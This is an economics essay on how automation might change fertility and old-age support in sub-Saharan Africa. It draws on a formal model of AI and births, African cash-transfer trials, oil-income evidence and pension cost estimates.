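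An extra child would also add little to a mother's income in old age. Today, each extra child adds an average of $45 a year. That would fall to about $11 if only 45 per cent of grown children worked and each of those gave $25. Births would probably fall once parents understood this, though custom and poor access to contraception could delay the fall. Almost none of the wives in the Nigerian survey had access to family planning.

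The old do worst in this scenario. A woman with six children would live on $118 a year, and one with three on $84.

A $300 pension affects the old far more than any plausible change in family size. If it displaced family support at the rate measured in South Africa, a mother's children would stop giving her the $68 they can still afford. She would then have $350, or $418 if they kept giving, before sharing any of it with children who have no work. If parents trust the pension, it also removes the need for seven children, so births are more likely to fall than without it.

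A grant to the young couple could have a different effect from a pension. In the model, a grant that replaced half of their lost earnings would raise the number of children from 2.8 to 4.1.

### A formal model of AI and births

Yango provides the nearest formal treatment of AI and births. Adults in the model work, raise children and save in the first part of their lives, then live on their savings. They also own the firms and receive their profits as dividends, d. They choose this number of children:

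n = (w + d)/(κw(2 + βγ))

The wage is w. Each child takes a share κ of the parent's time, which Yango sets at 0.1949. The weight on the future, β, is 0.96, and the chance of surviving into retirement, γ, is 0.93.

Without dividends, the wage cancels out, so every household has 1.77 children however much it earns. Yango's baseline of two children implies that dividends are about 13 per cent of the wage. If AI raised wages by 10 per cent and doubled dividends, the household would have 2.2 children.

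Yango finds that AI raises births modestly and attributes this to the income effect of higher wages. But in the formula, a higher wage alone slightly lowers births, because a parent gives up more pay for each hour spent on children. Births rise only if dividends grow faster than wages, so the result depends on who owns the machines.

The simulated effects are small. A 1 per cent improvement in AI's productivity raises output by about 0.11 per cent and the wage by about 0.027 per cent, but barely changes births. When AI and life expectancy vary equally, AI accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the variation in births.

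The effect on births is less clear when AI replaces labour very easily. According to the paper's abstract, births fall once the elasticity of substitution is high enough, which in the baseline means above about 3. In the simulations, the rise in births instead shrinks to almost zero. The formula also allows a third outcome, in which births would rise if wages fell while dividends held up, because children would cost less in lost earnings.

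The farming couple in Nigeria owns no shares, so the model's main reason for births to rise does not apply to them. The income from the husband's land is the closest thing they have to a dividend. If machines made land more valuable while lowering wages, families with secure land might have more children in both Yango's model and the simple one, but families without land would not gain.

Yango's model was built with the United States in mind and leaves out most of what matters to the couple. It assumes that children do no work and give their parents nothing in old age, that everyone can find work at the going wage, and that no profits go abroad. When people live longer, births fall in Yango's model because parents save more for retirement, but they rise in Hannusch and Yum's version where children support the old. Yango's model is therefore useful for thinking about wages and ownership, but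 it cannot predict births where children are the main source of old-age support.

### What cash payments did to births

Cash transfers are the best test of whether public payments would encourage larger families. The Nigerian programme is a demanding test because it paid women only if they became pregnant. Carneiro and colleagues randomly chose which of 210 villages would take part. A mother received $22 a month from when a test confirmed her pregnancy until the child was two. The payment equalled 12 per cent of the household's earnings and doubled the money the average wife had.

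Over four years, women in villages without the programme had 1.44 births on average. Women had 0.004 more births under one version of the programme and 0.026 more under the other, and neither increase was distinguishable from zero. The two versions differed only in how much health advice families received. The model of the farming couple predicts about 0.17 more births if the $22 payments are permanent. The actual payments were temporary and covered only one child, so families had less reason to respond than the model assumes. Even so, the result suggests that the figure of 7.2 children in the scenario with better tools is too high.

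The women kept control of the money and mostly invested it in animals and trading. By the end their earnings had risen by $17 a month, while their husbands' had not clearly changed. The share of births within two years of the previous child rose from 12 to 17 per cent, so some couples seem to have had a baby sooner to qualify.

A larger payment in Kenya had a similar effect on the timing of births. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) studied a charity's one-time grants of $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in 653 villages, with the recipient villages chosen at random. The grant was worth about nine months of household spending. The share of women giving birth rose by 10 per cent while the money was arriving, then returned to normal, and completed fertility did not change.

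The grants also reduced infant deaths by 48 per cent, from about 40 to 21 per 1,000 births, among families that had a baby around the time of the payments. Women close to giving birth worked 24 fewer hours a week, and more of them delivered in hospital. A payment can therefore raise the number of surviving children without more births. But in a family with six births, a fall in infant deaths of this size would mean only about 0.1 more surviving children.

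Other African results are similar. *Unconditional Government Social Cash Transfer in Africa Does Not Increase Fertility* reports a randomized trial in Zambia in which government payments to families with a child under five did not change overall fertility over four years. A policy brief, *Unconditional Government Social Cash Transfers in Africa Do Not Increase Fertility*, adds that births among Zambian women under 25 were lower after three years, but not after four. It also found no increase in the number of babies in households in Malawi after one year or Kenya after two. *Impacts of Cash Transfers on Gender Equality in Africa* reports that cash delayed pregnancy and child marriage in about half of the settings examined.

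Some programmes elsewhere did raise births. Carneiro and colleagues list a randomized study in Honduras, where the chance of a birth rose by 2 to 4 percentage points. Families there could join the programme after it had started, so a new baby might make them eligible. Weaker, non-experimental studies link payments to more births in Argentina, India and Pakistan. A grant for every adult, with or without children, would not reward births in this way.

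Payments could also affect births by changing how mothers work. *Universal Basic Income* (2023) reports that in rural Kenya, a long-term promise of enough money for basic needs did not change how much people worked overall but moved them from wage jobs to self-employment. Self-employment is easier to combine with childcare, so a mother would lose less income with each child. The summary gives no results for births.

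People in these trials could still work, and most of the payments were small or temporary. The trials are therefore good evidence that modest grants do not make African families much larger, but weaker evidence about automation at home, where a permanent grant might be most of a family's income.

### Countries that live on oil

Oil is a partial precedent for highly automated production because it brings in large sums while employing few people. In *Mother Africa*, Gradstein and Ishak compared oil-producing African provinces with others as world oil prices changed. Higher oil income reduced births in the producing provinces, and parents there gave their children more schooling. Provinces do not control the world price, so this is better evidence than a simple comparison of rich and poor places.

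Comparisons of whole countries are less favourable. *Fertility and the oil curse*, which covers 1970 to 2020, finds that more oil was associated with lower fertility up to a certain amount of oil, and with higher fertility beyond it. The link works partly through women's employment and education. *Oil discoveries and gender inequality* (2022) cites earlier research that found fewer women working in oil-producing countries, and notes that larger families could explain this.

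Both patterns can hold. Oil money may lower births where it pays for schools and creates jobs for women, and raise them where it supports families while women stay at home. If so, automation's effect on births would depend on whether women still had work worth delaying a birth for. Unstable oil income was also associated with higher fertility, which suggests that a pension tied to export earnings would be a poor substitute for children's support in old age.

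### What a pension would cost

A social pension is cheap where few people are old. In high-fertility economies about 3 per cent of people are over 65. If each receives 20 per cent of average income per head, the cost is

0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent of GDP

The benefit in this example is realistic by African standards. Rossi and Godard report that the region's well-developed social pensions pay 15 to 20 per cent of average income, although Namibia's paid about 40 per cent in 1996. The other eligible shares in the table are assumed values for a pension that starts at 60 and for a later period when the population has aged.

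| Share of people eligible | Cost at 20% of income per head | Cost at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6% of GDP | 1.2% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

In the poorest countries, however, 20 per cent of average income is not enough to live on. Where income per head is $1,000 a year, that share comes to 55 cents a day. A pension of a dollar a day would equal 36.5 per cent of income per head and cost 1.1 per cent of GDP. A government that collected 10 per cent of GDP in taxes would have to spend about a ninth of its revenue on the pension, which is a large but not impossible commitment when it also has to pay for schools and clinics.

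### Who pays if the profits go abroad

Automation should make an economy as a whole richer, but a government can use the gains only if it can tax them. Suppose a company in Kano pays 100 clerks $1,500 a year each, then replaces them with foreign software that costs $60,000 a year. The company saves $90,000 a year. If the government taxes wages at 10 per cent and the company's extra profit at 20 per cent, it loses $15,000 and gains $18,000. The net gain of $3,000 would pay for ten pensions of $300, but 100 people have lost their jobs.

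If foreign owners moved the company's extra profit abroad, the government would lose the $15,000. It cannot tax the software supplier's profit in either case. It could put a 15 per cent levy on the $60,000 payment and collect $9,000, but the supplier might raise its price. Land, minerals and sales to local customers are safer to tax because they are harder to move abroad. However, a tax on sales would fall partly on the poor families the pension is meant to help.

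When profits leave the country, pensions are also harder to afford than their share of GDP suggests. If foreign owners took a third of GDP abroad, a pension costing 0.6 per cent of GDP would take 0.9 per cent of the income that remained.

When automation happens abroad, the country that loses the work may have nothing to tax. An automated shirt factory in Poland can take orders away from one in Ethiopia even if its owner has no business in Ethiopia. Ethiopia would then have to pay for pensions from its other income or depend on transfers from richer countries. The sums are small relative to the world economy. Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 40 million people over 65, so paying each of them a dollar a day would cost about $15 billion a year, a little over 0.01 per cent of world output.

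Making such transfers reliable for decades is harder, since a foreign parliament can cut its aid budget in any year. Donors could instead pay into a fund that the recipient country owns and cannot easily spend on anything else.

### How soon births and old-age support would change

A trusted pension can affect births within a decade. In Namibia the gap between regions closed within that time, and in Namibia and Brazil women over 30 responded most. In the invented country with five births per woman, women have about 2.05 of those births after age 30. If these later births fell by 24 per cent, as yearly births did among Brazilian women aged 30 to 44, the total fertility rate would fall from 5.0 to 4.5.

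The population would still grow, because past high fertility has left many young people who have yet to become parents. Demographers call this population momentum. In the table, the number of women of childbearing age in the invented country grows by 86 per cent over three decades, as the United Nations projects for the countries where fertility stays above 2.1 the longest.

| Births per woman after three decades | Change in annual births |
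|---|---|
| 5.0, no change | +86% |
| 4.5, with the Brazilian response | +68% |
| 4.0, with one child fewer | +49% |
| 2.7 | None |

The figures are rough because they ignore differences in the women's ages and the decline already under way for other reasons.

A fall in births takes even longer to affect the labour market and pension costs. A child born in 2035 would start work in the 2050s and reach 65 in 2100. Everyone who will be over 65 before 2091 is already alive, so fewer births cannot reduce the number of pensioners before then.

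Suppose the wife in the farming couple is 24 and her husband is 41 in 2026, and automation reaches Nigeria in 2040, when they are 38 and 55. At the invented country's birth rates, she would have only about 0.6 more births on average, so she would already have had most of her children. Her husband will be 65 in 2050. She will be 65 in 2067 and will probably be a widow by then. If her children have no work, whether she has enough to live on will depend mainly on the pension.
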